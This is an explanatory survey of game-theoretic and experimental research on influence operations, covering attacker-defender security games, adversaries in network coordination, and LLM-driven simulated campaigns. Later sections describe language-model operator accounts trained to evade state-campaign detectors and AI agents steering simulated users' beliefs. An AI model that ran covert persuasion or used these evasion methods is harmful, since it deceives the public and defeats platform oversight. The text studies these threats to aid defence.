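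Cisternas and Vásquez find that when their game has several equilibria, users are best off in the one where producers write the most false stories. Many users check stories in that equilibrium, so false stories make up a smaller share of what circulates, and more news circulates overall. A defender who measured success by how many false stories producers write would choose an equilibrium that is worse for users.

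The regulator in Acemoglu and colleagues' model wants users' beliefs to be as close to the truth as possible. In their example, users who don't see the article turn to an offline source that is right 80 percent of the time, so showing a probably false article to more people can make beliefs less accurate. If the offline source were worse, or there were none, the same policy could help. A defender with this goal therefore needs to know what people would read instead.

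Autonomy is harder to express as a payoff. It could instead be a rule that the defender may give users information, such as an article's origin or a warning, but may not hide posts or decide who sees them. Where most users can recognise a falsehood once they know its origin, this rule does not reduce accuracy, since showing the origin works better than removing posts. But it also stops the defender from limiting how far users are separated, which may be the only remedy when the platform itself creates the closed groups. Information can also steer people. A warning that makes voters more confident in an election is valuable if the count is honest, but similar articles could reassure people about a dishonest count.

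A defender with a preferred candidate may label true stories that hurt that candidate, and so become an attacker. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* cites an experiment in which maliciously assigned labels made authentic content less credible. The models of Acemoglu and colleagues and of Cisternas and Vásquez don't allow for this, because their removals and filters never affect a true story. If a partisan platform in the example labelled 25 true posts as well as 25 false ones, half of the other 50 would be true, as before, and a user who knew this would go back to sharing nothing.

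## When people do not play the equilibrium

To predict behaviour from an equilibrium, a modeller has to know which equilibrium people will reach and what their payoffs are, and has to assume that everyone picks their best option every time. The first two requirements caused problems in the earlier games. The Senate game had hundreds of thousands of equilibria, and a defender who slightly misjudged the attacker's payoffs could lose a lot. Laboratory experiments mostly test the assumption about choice, because researchers can set the payoffs themselves, tell participants what each option is worth, and count how often people take the best one.

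### An attacker who makes mistakes

In a *quantal response*, people choose better options more often, but not always. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built an equilibrium concept on this idea in 1995. If option *i* is worth *U*ᵢ to the attacker, the attacker chooses it with probability

*q*ᵢ = e^(*λU*ᵢ) / Σₖ e^(*λU*ₖ),

where the sum covers all the options. The number *λ* is the attacker's *sensitivity* to payoffs. At zero, the attacker chooses completely at random, and as *λ* grows, the choice approaches a best response. If one option is worth *d* more than another, the attacker chooses it e^(*λd*) times as often.

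In the general-sum example with two channels, a defender who commits did best with a coverage of 1/3 on A. The attacker is then indifferent between the channels. The defender loses 100 if the attacker chooses B, as assumed in the solution, but 400 if it chooses A. An attacker with any finite sensitivity would choose each channel half the time, so the defender would lose 250 on average.

If the defender covers each channel half the time, A is worth 150 to the attacker and B is worth 300. With a sensitivity of 0.01 per unit of payoff, the attacker chooses B about 82 percent of the time, and the defender loses about 177. The table gives the average loss for other levels of coverage and sensitivity:

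| Coverage of A | Perfect attacker | Sensitivity 0.05 | Sensitivity 0.01 | Random attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 34% | 102 | 227 | 245 | 249 |
| 40% | 120 | 131 | 205 | 240 |
| 50% | 150 | 150 | 177 | 225 |
| 2/3 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The second row shows that a slight increase in the coverage of A, which breaks the tie for a perfect attacker, has little effect on an attacker who makes mistakes. At 34 percent, B is worth only six more than A to the attacker, and such a small difference hardly changes its choice. The defender has to make the target it would prefer to be attacked clearly more attractive. At a sensitivity of 0.01, the best coverage of A is about 52 percent.

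The formula can also describe a defender who makes mistakes. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) shows that a less sensitive defender is less likely to choose the best investment and loses more when attacked. The experiments below mostly exclude such mistakes because a computer chooses the defender's coverage.

### Eight gates and three guards

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) tested these ideas with an online game based on Los Angeles airport. The player was a thief who chose one of eight gates, three of which had guards. The screen showed the chance that each gate had a guard, what the player would win if it had none or lose if it had one, and the defender's payoffs. Each point was worth one cent.

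Yang and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They combined seven sets of payoffs with ten ways of computing the coverage to make 70 games, each played by 80 to 91 people. Players did not learn whether they had succeeded until the end, so they could not adapt.

About two thirds of the choices differed from a perfect maximiser's. In one game, the coverage computed for a perfect attacker made all eight gates worth about one point to the player. The tie-breaking rule predicts that everyone will choose gate 2, which would give the defender an average of 5.8 points, but only 11 percent of players chose it. The defender's actual average, calculated from the published payoffs and choices, was about −0.15. With the same payoffs, coverage planned for a quantal response gave the defender about 1.3 points.

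In six of the seven sets of payoffs, coverage planned for a quantal response did significantly better than coverage planned for a perfect attacker. Yang and colleagues also tried *prospect theory*, a psychological model in which people exaggerate small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. Coverage based on it generally did worse than coverage based on quantal response.

Quantal response was no better than perfect maximisation at predicting an individual's choice, because both models give the same gate as the most likely one. It was better at predicting how choices would spread over the eight gates. On a measure of the distance between predicted and actual shares, where zero is a perfect prediction, quantal response scored about 0.22 and perfect maximisation 0.76. A defender facing many attackers, or one attacker many times, needs to know this spread more than the single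 most likely target.

### Separate weights for coverage, reward and penalty

In the same game, gates 6 and 8 never had guards, and each paid one point. A player who cared only about expected payoffs would be indifferent between them, yet 27 percent chose gate 8 and 8 percent chose gate 6. One difference on the screen was the penalty for meeting a guard, which was 3 points at gate 8 and 10 at gate 6. No player could have incurred either penalty, but it probably still put people off. (The defender's payoffs at the two gates also differed.)

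Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, extended quantal response to allow for this. They replaced the expected payoff with a *subjective utility*, a weighted sum of what the player sees:

*Û*ᵢ = *w*₁ × coverage + *w*₂ × reward + *w*₃ × penalty.

The penalty is a negative number. The probability of choosing each gate follows the same formula as before, with *Û*ᵢ in place of *U*ᵢ and *λ* set to 1. From the choices of 33 people, Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Raising a gate's coverage by ten percentage points therefore deters players about as much as cutting its reward by 2.7 points.

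They then compared the predictions with choices in games that used 100 other sets of payoffs. A statistical test found the weighted model consistent with the observed choices in 51 percent of cases, and plain quantal response in only 8 percent. Adding weights for the defender's reward and penalty did not help. The weighted model's weights do not suit every game. In the game with gates 6 and 8, the model would predict that about half the players choose gate 8, twice the actual share.

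Nguyen and colleagues gave the model a harder test by comparing how well a defender does with it and with MATCH, which does not try to predict the attacker's mistakes but limits how much they can harm the defender. In the version they tested, the defender may lose at most one point for every point the attacker loses by a mistake. In the two-channel example, MATCH gives a coverage of exactly one half. An attacker who then chooses A by mistake loses 150, and so does the defender.

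The whole study covered 547 people and 11,102 games. In the first comparison, with 22 sets of payoffs, the weighted model did significantly better than MATCH in 13, worse in one, and about as well in the other eight. Much of this advantage disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues built the weights into MATCH and tuned it. The weighted model then did better in five comparisons and worse in three, so a good description of the attacker's mistakes may matter more than the method that uses it.

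They also recruited 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. These experts were closer to choosing perfectly than the online workers, with an estimated sensitivity of 0.91 per point compared with 0.77. The experts were therefore about 2.5 times as likely to choose an option as one worth a point less, compared with 2.2 times for the workers. Coverage planned with the workers' weights still gave the defender a better result than coverage planned for a perfect attacker in all 22 cases, and the difference was significant in 19. It did better than MATCH in six cases and worse in three.

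### When attackers learn from success

Propagandists and poachers strike repeatedly and can learn what works. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) studied this with a game in which the player is a poacher choosing where to set a snare in a park of 25 cells, nine of which have rangers. The same people played five rounds over several weeks. An average of 38 people per test finished all five, earning $7.60 each.

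After each round, the defender fitted a model to the choices so far and computed new coverage. In the second round, every model that Kar and colleagues took from earlier research did significantly worse than *maximin* coverage, which makes the defender's worst possible outcome as good as it can be without taking the attacker's motives into account. On one map, a version of Nguyen and colleagues' model gave the defender an average of −5.26, compared with −0.18 for maximin. On another map, the same model needed all five rounds to make up for its early losses, and none of the other models from earlier research made up for theirs on either map.

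Kar and colleagues attribute these losses to the kind of data the defender had, not the amount. All the players had faced the same coverage in the first round, so the defender knew only how they responded to a few levels of protection and had to extrapolate to the rest. With the original formula, the estimated weight on coverage was even positive, which implied that poachers preferred better-protected cells. A defender who relied on this estimate would always guard the same cells and never protect the others.

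The players also adapted. Of those who had succeeded in one round, 75 percent attacked a similar target in the next, compared with 52 percent of those who had failed. Kar and colleagues built this into a model they call SHARP:

1. For each kind of target, the model subtracts the number of failed attacks from the number of successful ones and divides by the total. Three successes and one failure give a score of 0.5.
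2. It averages the scores over the rounds so far and makes targets with high scores more attractive to the simulated attacker.
3. For kinds of target that no one has seen yet, it borrows the scores of the five most similar ones.
4. It trusts the scores less in early rounds. After the first of five rounds, they have a quarter of their full effect.

SHARP gave the defender better results than the other models. In the second round on the first map, it scored −0.10, slightly better than maximin. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), a longer version of the study, reports that SHARP also did better against wildlife security experts in an Indonesian national park.

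The players treated high coverage as higher than it was and low or medium coverage as lower, which is the reverse of what prospect theory predicts. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also found a pattern that contradicts prospect theory. A defender who assumed that attackers exaggerate small risks might spread protection thinly over many targets, and these players would have largely ignored it.

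Defenders show a similar habit. In an experiment in *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 people each protected one of six nodes per round for 40 rounds against a program that learned as it played. They were more likely to choose the same node again after a success than after a failure. An attacker who noticed this could predict their choices, which is one reason to let a computer randomise them.

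Half the participants also saw forecasts based on the attacker's behaviour, but these did not reliably improve protection. The experiment had too few people to detect a small benefit, and the attacker chose mostly at random in the early rounds, when there was little to forecast. Participants also picked which version to join, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

### Reaching agreement when people want different things

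The other experiments test whether people in a network can agree. In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (2009), Kearns, Judd and colleagues had 36 students each control one node of a network from a computer. The students had one minute to all choose the same colour, red or blue, and could see only their neighbours' choices. If they succeeded, everyone earned money, but some earned more for red and others more for blue, for example $1.25 for one colour and $0.75 for the other. If they failed, nobody earned anything.

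Equilibrium predicts almost nothing here. If at least two people have chosen each colour when time runs out, nobody could have produced agreement alone, so nobody would have gained by switching. Of the 69 billion possible outcomes, only the 72 with exactly one dissenter are not equilibria. Since unanimous results and nearly every kind of failure are equilibria, only an experiment can show which to expect.

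The students agreed in 55 of 81 games. In 27 games, Kearns and colleagues gave the 6, 9 or 14 best-connected people a preference for one colour and everyone else a preference for the other. The group agreed in 24 of these games, always on the minority's colour. Usually most people started with the majority's choice, and the minority then got them to switch. Kearns and colleagues did not try a poorly connected minority of the same size, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being well connected from other advantages of a small group.

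When the two sides were equal in number, links between them helped the group agree. It agreed in 14 of 18 games in which people were linked mostly to the other side, but in only 17 of 36 when links were balanced or mostly within each side. Strong preferences could help or hurt agreement. Groups agreed in 22 of 27 games when only one side cared strongly, but in only 14 of 27 when both did. The side that cared strongly got its colour in 18 of the 22 agreements.

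Players who held out for their preferred colour early in the game tended to earn more, but the most successful player still gave way in 27 of the 55 games that ended in agreement. Kearns and colleagues reproduced some of the group's behaviour with a simple rule, in which each person chooses a colour with probability proportional to its payment times the share of neighbours showing it. For example, if red pays $1.25, blue pays $0.75 and 40 percent of neighbours show red, the person chooses red about 53 percent of the time. As in quantal response, people are more likely to choose the better option but do not always choose it.

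### Hidden adversaries

*Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (Hajaj, Yu and colleagues, 2019) added people whose goal was to prevent agreement. Twenty ordinary players had a minute to agree on a colour, for a bonus of $0.20 each. Zero, two or five adversaries played among them, and each earned $0.40 if the others failed. Nobody, including the adversaries, knew who the other adversaries were. The study had 556 participants and 1,080 games.

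Groups without adversaries agreed 58 percent of the time, and adversaries made agreement less likely. Sometimes they formed a separator, splitting the ordinary players into parts that could learn about one another only through the adversaries. This happened in 16 percent of games with two adversaries and 34 percent of games with five, and the groups then agreed only 14 to 15 percent of the time. That is close to the 17 percent or so expected if two isolated halves each had a 58 percent chance of agreeing internally and their colours matched half the time. Adversaries also caused confusion without cutting the network, so that even direct neighbours agreed less often.

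Letting neighbours message one another helped most. It made agreement 23.5 percent more likely without adversaries, 35.1 percent more likely with two and 54.5 percent more likely with five. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, two adversaries made no significant difference when people could send messages, but reduced the rate of agreement by over 30 percent when they could not.

An earlier study had found that messages between neighbours were of little use, but its players could also see a bar showing how close the whole group was to agreement. Hajaj and colleagues removed the bar, and messages became valuable. Messages seem to matter most when people have no other way, such as an opinion poll for voters, to find out what the rest of the group is doing.

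The second possible remedy was to mark up to five ordinary players as trustworthy, so that their neighbours could see it. Earlier models had suggested that such *trusted nodes* would make a network much more robust, but in the experiment they made almost no difference on average. The models assumed that attackers could not affect a trusted node, whereas the trusted players did not know who the adversaries were and could be misled like anyone else. Their neighbours also gave less weight to their choices than to those of others when choosing a first colour.

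Trusted players did help when there were five adversaries and people could send messages. *Robust coordination in adversarial social networks* (Hajaj, Joveski and colleagues, 2021) reports the same exception. This suggests that a platform's badge confirming an account is genuine will do little unless the account's owner also has reliable information and a way to pass it on.

The adversaries were surprisingly restrained. They tended to choose colours that their neighbours had not chosen, but less strongly than ordinary players tended to follow their neighbours. They made only limited use of messages for their own ends. Hajaj and colleagues suspect they were trying to avoid discovery. If so, the threat of exposure limits attackers even when nobody exposes them. The models of planted opinions leave out this benefit.

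### Choosing who sees whose vote

An attacker may not need to persuade anyone if it can arrange whose opinions people see. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a two-party voting game. Players earned money for a result that suited their party but also had a reason to avoid deadlock. A network determined whose voting intentions each player could see.

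The network can favour one side even when the parties are equal in size and every person has the same reach. In a simplified example, two parties, X and Y, have six members each, and everyone sees the intentions of three other people and is visible to three others.

| Who is looking | What each of them sees |
|---|---|
| All six members of X | Two X, one Y |
| Three members of Y | Two X, one Y |
| The other three members of Y | Three Y |

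Nine of the twelve people see a majority for X, so if everyone follows the majority they see, X wins by 9 to 3. Party Y has wasted much of its influence on three people who already agreed with it, just as a gerrymandered map packs one party's voters into a few districts.

Stewart and colleagues found that such networks could sway the vote in experiments with 2,520 people. Zealots, who never change their vote, and automated bots made the effect larger if they were in the right positions. A few bots may therefore matter because of who sees them, even if their arguments persuade nobody. The study also concluded, as quoted in the University of Houston's *How Do Social Networks Shape Political Decision-Making?*, that one party can gain by arranging the network, but if several do it, the group remains deadlocked. Two users who each exaggerate their opinions face the same kind of trap.

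### Following peers to a worse choice

In Sarkar, Shakarian and colleagues' *Can social influence be exploited to compromise security*, 357 people played bank security officers who chose one of six cyber-defence providers in each of 18 rounds. The best provider stopped seven attacks a round and the others stopped six, and players earned two cents for each attack stopped. For the first 12 rounds, they learned by trial and error. In the last six, most of them also saw the choices of six supposed colleagues, which were actually programs. Some or all of the programs recommended the same inferior provider, the decoy.

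The table shows what people chose in the last round:

| Colleagues choosing the decoy in rounds 13 to 18 | Not choosing the best provider | Choosing the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 46% | 9% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 31% | 18% |
| 1, 1, 1, 4, 5, 6 | 49% | 23% |

Sarkar et al. emphasise that the late surge led 1.5 times as many people away from the best provider as the steady single signal. But 46 percent of those who saw no signals also ended up with an inferior provider, so the surge hardly increased the number of mistakes. It changed which inferior provider people chose, and the share who chose the decoy more than doubled. This would suit an attacker who had compromised that product. In another group, most of the participants' colleagues adopted the decoy right away. The share of people choosing it fell from 30 percent at first to 19 percent by the last round, so an attacker does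 better to apply the pressure shortly before the decision.

### Small stakes and small groups

Equilibrium predicted individual choices poorly, but people responded to incentives in roughly the expected direction, avoiding heavily guarded gates and going for larger rewards. In a separate experiment on coordination in networks, Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues (2018) found that choices moved closer to the theory's prediction when people could communicate. Equilibrium may therefore describe an experienced, well-informed group better than strangers on their first attempt.

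The stakes were low in all these experiments. The best provider in Sarkar and colleagues' game was worth only two cents more per round than any other, and players in the first set of gate games earned an average bonus of $1.45 for 40 games. Quantal response implies that people make more mistakes when mistakes lose them less, so an attacker with a great deal to gain would probably make fewer errors than these players did. The intelligence experts also played for small stakes, so their results show the effect of training and aptitude but not of higher stakes.

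The estimated sensitivities also depend on the units. A value of 0.77 per point, estimated in a game with rewards of up to ten points, can't be used to predict how a propagandist weighs 100 voters against 200, and nobody has measured the 0.01 used in the two-channel example. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's sensitivity can choose coverage that works reasonably well over the whole range. Covering each channel half the time loses between 150 and 225 voters, whether the attacker is perfect, random or anywhere in between. The textbook solution loses 100 against a perfect attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour and 250 against everyone else.

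The groups were also small, with 20 to 36 people in the two agreement experiments, and their games lasted a minute. Kearns and colleagues used the same 36 students for all 81 games, so their results partly reflect the habits of one group. Both experiments required unanimity, which let one stubborn person block a result. An election needs only a majority, so a few hidden adversaries could probably do less harm there, although they would have months to do it.

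These limits matter less for users than for attackers. Someone deciding whether to share a story has about as little at stake as a participant in one of these games, and is just as likely to decide in seconds after glancing at what a few friends have done. An intelligence service can take weeks to decide, test its messages and compute its best response with the same software the defender uses. Until there is better evidence, a defender would be prudent to assume that attackers will make few mistakes and users many.

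## Simulated populations and trained opponents

An intelligence service with thousands of accounts decides what each one posts, when, and in reply to whom, and it revises those decisions as people react. This game has too many possible strategies to list in a payoff table, so researchers build a simulator, a program that plays out a campaign for any pair of strategies and returns each side's payoff.

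### Turning a simulator into a game

Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, survey a systematic way to analyse games with a simulator. The analyst picks a few strategies for each player, runs the simulator many times for every combination, and averages the results into a payoff table called an *empirical game*. The analyst solves this small game, then looks for a strategy outside the table that does better against the solution. Such a strategy *refutes* the solution, so the analyst adds it to the table and solves the game again.

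If a simulator of the two-channel game includes only attackers who always use the larger channel, the defender's best strategy is to protect that channel every day, and the defender loses no voters. With the same strategy, the defender would lose 300 voters to an attacker who uses the smaller channel.

Payoffs averaged from random runs are slightly wrong, which can create *spurious* equilibria that the real game does not have. Wellman and colleagues found many of these in small auction games after 100 runs per combination of strategies, and fewer as they increased the number to 1,000. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) shows that, with enough runs, there is a high probability that every equilibrium of the real game is an approximate equilibrium in the table of averaged payoffs, and that every approximate equilibrium in the table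 is also an approximate equilibrium of the real game.

The simplest formula in the survey gives the number of runs per combination as *c*² ln(2*k*/*δ*)/(2*ε*²), where *c* is the range of possible results, *k* the number of payoffs, *ε* the largest acceptable error and *δ* the acceptable chance of exceeding it. In the two-channel game, estimating all four payoffs to within 10 voters with 95 percent confidence takes about 9,100 runs per combination. One supply-chain game in the survey needed seven hours of computing per run. At that speed, the two-channel estimates would take one processor about 29 years.

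Analysts cannot think of every strategy, so newer methods train programs to find them. *Policy-space response oracles*, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, resemble the double oracle method from the polling-place game. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes the loop, which solves the current table, trains a new program for each player against that solution, adds these programs to the table and repeats.

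When training finds no better reply, one may still exist, because a longer run or a differently built program might find it. The double oracle's exhaustive search rules this out. Some researchers also skip the table and let attacker and defender train against each other in turn. Without further checks, they cannot say how close the result is to an equilibrium, because the two sides may keep switching in response to each other, as they did with fixed choices in the two-channel game.

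### A simulated campaign without an opponent

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an entire influence campaign on an artificial social media platform. The inputs are a population of civilians, a smaller group of operator accounts, and an opinion that the operators want to change. Each civilian has a persona, a place in a network of followers and an opinion between 0 and 10. At each step, a language model chooses what the selected civilians and operators do, given the posts they can see. A manager, also run by the language model, privately guides the operators and can revise its guidance. The campaign has ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the result.

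A fixed formula determines how far opinions move. When a civilian sees a post, the language model rates the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and its own confidence in the rating. The simulator multiplies persuasiveness and confidence by the civilian's trust in the source, a personal weight, a factor that shrinks with repetition, and a rate of change set for the topic. The civilian's opinion moves by that amount in the post's direction. Posts from a source in which the civilian has no trust therefore have no effect, and no post can move an opinion in the opposite direction unless one of these factors is negative.

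Each test used 13 pairs of runs with 10,000 civilians. One run in each pair had 1,000 operators and a manager, and the other had neither. Compared with the runs without a campaign, support for eating insects rose by 0.132 points, trust in Russia rose by 0.130, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. About half of the civilians had some interaction involving an operator. The system also handled a single larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators.

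All three shifts are statistically significant, but this means only that the simulator produces them consistently. Their size depends on rates of change chosen by Olejnik and colleagues, who say that the results do not estimate real persuasion. The same language model wrote and rated the posts, so it may have overrated its own writing.

The comparison is with no campaign, so it does not show how much the manager's revisions add over a fixed plan. The simulation also has no defender, and Olejnik and colleagues list moderation and counter-campaigns as future work. IO Factory could supply the payoffs for an empirical game, but so far it is an *agent-based model*, a simulation that plays out chosen behaviours without searching for better replies. Wellman and colleagues consider such models too flexible on their own, because modellers can get almost any outcome by choosing suitable behaviours.

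### Detectors and operators that train in turn

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, include a defender, a program that tries to recognise accounts belonging to state-backed campaigns. They use Twitter's archives of 20 such campaigns from 2018 to 2021, along with ordinary accounts that posted about the same topics at similar rates. They train on 12 of the campaigns and test on the other 8.

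The operator program chooses the emotion, type and timing of each post, and a separate language model writes the text. The detector reads an account's history one post at a time and decides whether to flag the account, clear it or wait for more evidence. It gains 1 for a correct decision and loses 1 for a false alarm or 2 for a missed operator. It also loses a small amount for waiting. The operator's payoff depends on evading detection, attracting engagement, or both, so the game is general-sum.

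1. Tian and Rizoiu set up ten games, nine with different combinations of starting behaviour and goal for the operator, and one with an operator that never adapts.
2. In each of the nine adaptive games, operator and detector take turns to improve. Each sometimes trains on the other's earlier versions, so that it does not forget how to deal with them.
3. They rank the resulting operators by how often the detectors miss them.
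4. They train one new detector against all ten, starting with the easiest.

Instead of computing an equilibrium, Tian and Rizoiu freeze each finished detector, train a new operator against it for 100 rounds, and measure how many of the operator's accounts escape detection. The table compares the results with those of a detector trained only on the archives. The first column gives the F₁ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

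| Detector's training | F₁ on campaigns by new actors | Missed adaptive operators | Missed after a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives only | 0.62 | 43% | 52–81% |
| One adaptive game (operators that had first practised evasion) | 0.67 | 29% | 31–64% |
| All ten operators, random order | 0.74 | 22% | 26–37% |
| All ten operators, easiest first | 0.81 | 15% | 18–23% |

Training against one adaptive opponent helped little with new actors, but variety and order in the training helped a lot. However, the best published detector in the comparison, which also uses links between accounts, scored 0.79 on new actors without any adaptive training. The strongest evidence for the new method is its results against fresh attacks, although an attacker given more than 100 rounds, or able to vary more than emotion, type and timing, might do better.

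Operators that trained only for engagement became easier to catch. A fixed detector's score against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92, because they learned the rapid, emotional retweeting that the archived campaigns had used. But operators that had learned to attract engagement before the game kept much of that advantage after they learned to evade detection, so reach and concealment conflict only partly.

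The best detector flags about 10 percent of the ordinary accounts. If one account in a thousand belonged to an operation, fewer than 1 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to one. The ordinary accounts in the test were chosen to resemble the campaigns, so the false-alarm rate might be lower across a whole platform, but a person would still have to review the flags.

### Attackers who settle for less

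*Community detection* software sorts a network's members into groups with many links inside them and few between them. A platform might use it to find a fraud ring, and a government might use it to find dissidents. In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) study people who add or remove a few links so that the software won't put them in the same group. They call these people the attacker, although they also mention privacy protection as a use. The defender then adds and removes links to recover the original groups.

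The attacker leads and the defender follows, the reverse of a security game. Both sides start from a detection program trained on the network and adjust their changes step by step. The attacker also calculates how each adjustment would alter the defender's response. The table shows the results for a network of 5,304 co-authors, on two measures that are higher when the targets are better hidden:

| Stage | Targets spread across groups | Targets hidden among outsiders |
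|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.61% | 34.11% |
| Attack that ignores the defender | 6.06% | 44.89% |
| Defence against that attack | 3.58% | 35.67% |
| Both sides adapt | 4.54% | 41.02% |

An attacker who ignores the defender makes the most effective changes, but these are also the easiest to spot and undo. An attacker who expects a response makes less conspicuous changes and keeps part of the gain. Across the six networks tested, this attacker kept 38 to 65 percent of the original gain by the first measure and 64 to 88 percent by the second. The networks linked authors, papers, products or images, not political users.

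Niu and colleagues prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists, which follows from each side having a finite number of possible changes. They do not prove that their procedure finds it. The procedure works by small adjustments, so it may stop at one plan when a very different one would do better.

### Do language-model agents need new models?

He, Shen and colleagues argue in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) that older opinion models assume people have limited rationality and little ability to coordinate. Language-model agents are hard to tell from people, hold a position indefinitely, adapt to the conversation and can be deployed in any number. Whoever controls them could therefore steer a population's beliefs.

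Their evidence is a simulation in which 200 language-model agents, modelled on Reddit users, discuss a topic for 50 rounds. In some runs, 80 more agents argue against the initial majority. The share of simulated users who agreed with the added agents rose by 33.2 percentage points on capitalism, 21.5 on Brexit, 12.5 on abortion and 0.5 on feminism. The researchers attribute the differences to a weak consensus on capitalism and a strong one on feminism. But without the added agents, 89 percent of users ended up in favour of capitalism and 80 percent in favour of feminism, which does not fit that explanation. The results are too uneven to justify the word "programmable".

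The older models already cover much of this. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, suppose that everyone hears everyone else equally, the 200 users have an intrinsic opinion of 1 and a stubbornness of ½, and the 80 agents always say −1. The agents are two sevenths of the participants, so the users' expressed opinion *z* satisfies

*z* = ½ + ½(5/7 × *z* − 2/7), which gives *z* = 5/9.

With 20 agents, the result would be 5/6. A coordinated group can therefore shift opinions in a model from 1990.

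That model fails to match two of the simulation's results. On abortion, 40 agents had a detectable effect and 20 did not, whereas the model has no threshold. The effect also outlasted the agents. When 80 agents left after 30 rounds, the share on their side ended 5.5 points higher than if they had never taken part, whereas in the model everyone returns to 1. Threshold models such as Granovetter's can produce both patterns, because they have several stable outcomes and a temporary push can move a group from one to another. The older models lack an attacker who adapts its argument to each person's replies. They reduce this to a number, such as a switching probability, which researchers would have to measure again for each new AI system.

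He and colleagues propose Stackelberg games in which the AI agents lead and anticipate how people will respond. They also suggest Markov games, in which play moves through a series of states, so that influence can build up. Both suit campaigns, but earlier opinion games already had players who commit first or take turns over many rounds. If the attacker leads and users follow, the solution describes the worst campaign. Finding the best defence requires a model in which the platform moves before the attacker, which adds a third level to a type of problem that is often NP-hard with two levels.

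A single AI agent among 50 users raised the opposing share from 10 to 43 percent when everyone saw its posts. The largest shift that 80 agents achieved among 200 users was only slightly larger. The platform's control over visibility may matter more than the number of accounts. He and colleagues note that public health agencies could also use such agents. They did not test opposing teams in one discussion, so it is unclear whether a defender's agents would cancel out an attacker's.

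### Whether simulated users behave like people

He and colleagues checked that their simulated users took up their assigned positions and changed them over time roughly as the real Reddit users had. This check does not test how real users would react to 80 AI opponents. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis" in the field, because many studies check only whether the output seems plausible or matches overall statistics. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) adds that nobody has convincingly shown that synthetic populations reproduce the attitudes of the groups they represent.

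One of the more direct tests compares a simulation with a field experiment. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 language-model agents feeds of real Twitter posts and added verified news to some of them. They compared the effect with an experiment in which YouTube recommended more news to real people:

| | Rise in news as a share of the feed | Rise in news as a share of engagement or viewing | Ratio |
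|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, two news posts added | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four news posts added | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |
| People on YouTube | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |

The direction is the same and the ratios are close, but this is a weak test. An agent that clicked on posts at random would also have a ratio of 1, since the share of news in its clicks would rise as fast as the share in its feed. The agents whose feeds changed about as much as people's feeds also matched people's behaviour less well than the other agents did.

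The largest effect in the simulation has not been compared with human data. Moving the two added news posts to the top of the feed raised news to 41 percent of engagement, compared with 8 percent when they appeared at random positions. Li and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect how language models read long inputs. Without any intervention, 70 percent of the agents' engagement went to the first three posts. A platform that relied on the simulation might overestimate how much reordering a feed changes what people engage with.

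Li and colleagues also cite research in which agents with demographic profiles reproduced 76 percent of experimental findings in marketing, and other work suggesting that language models' answers vary less than people's. Less variety would matter in games where behaviour spreads. In Granovetter's model, a riot depends on a few people with unusually low thresholds, so a population of near-average agents might never start one.

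Li and colleagues recommend the stronger test of publishing a simulator's predictions before running the human experiment. Researchers could also check whether simulators of influence campaigns reproduce the results of experiments they were not built to match. Given Velez and colleagues' chatbot and a similar population, a good simulator should reproduce both the tiny effect of covert persuasion and the much larger effect of an open conversation.
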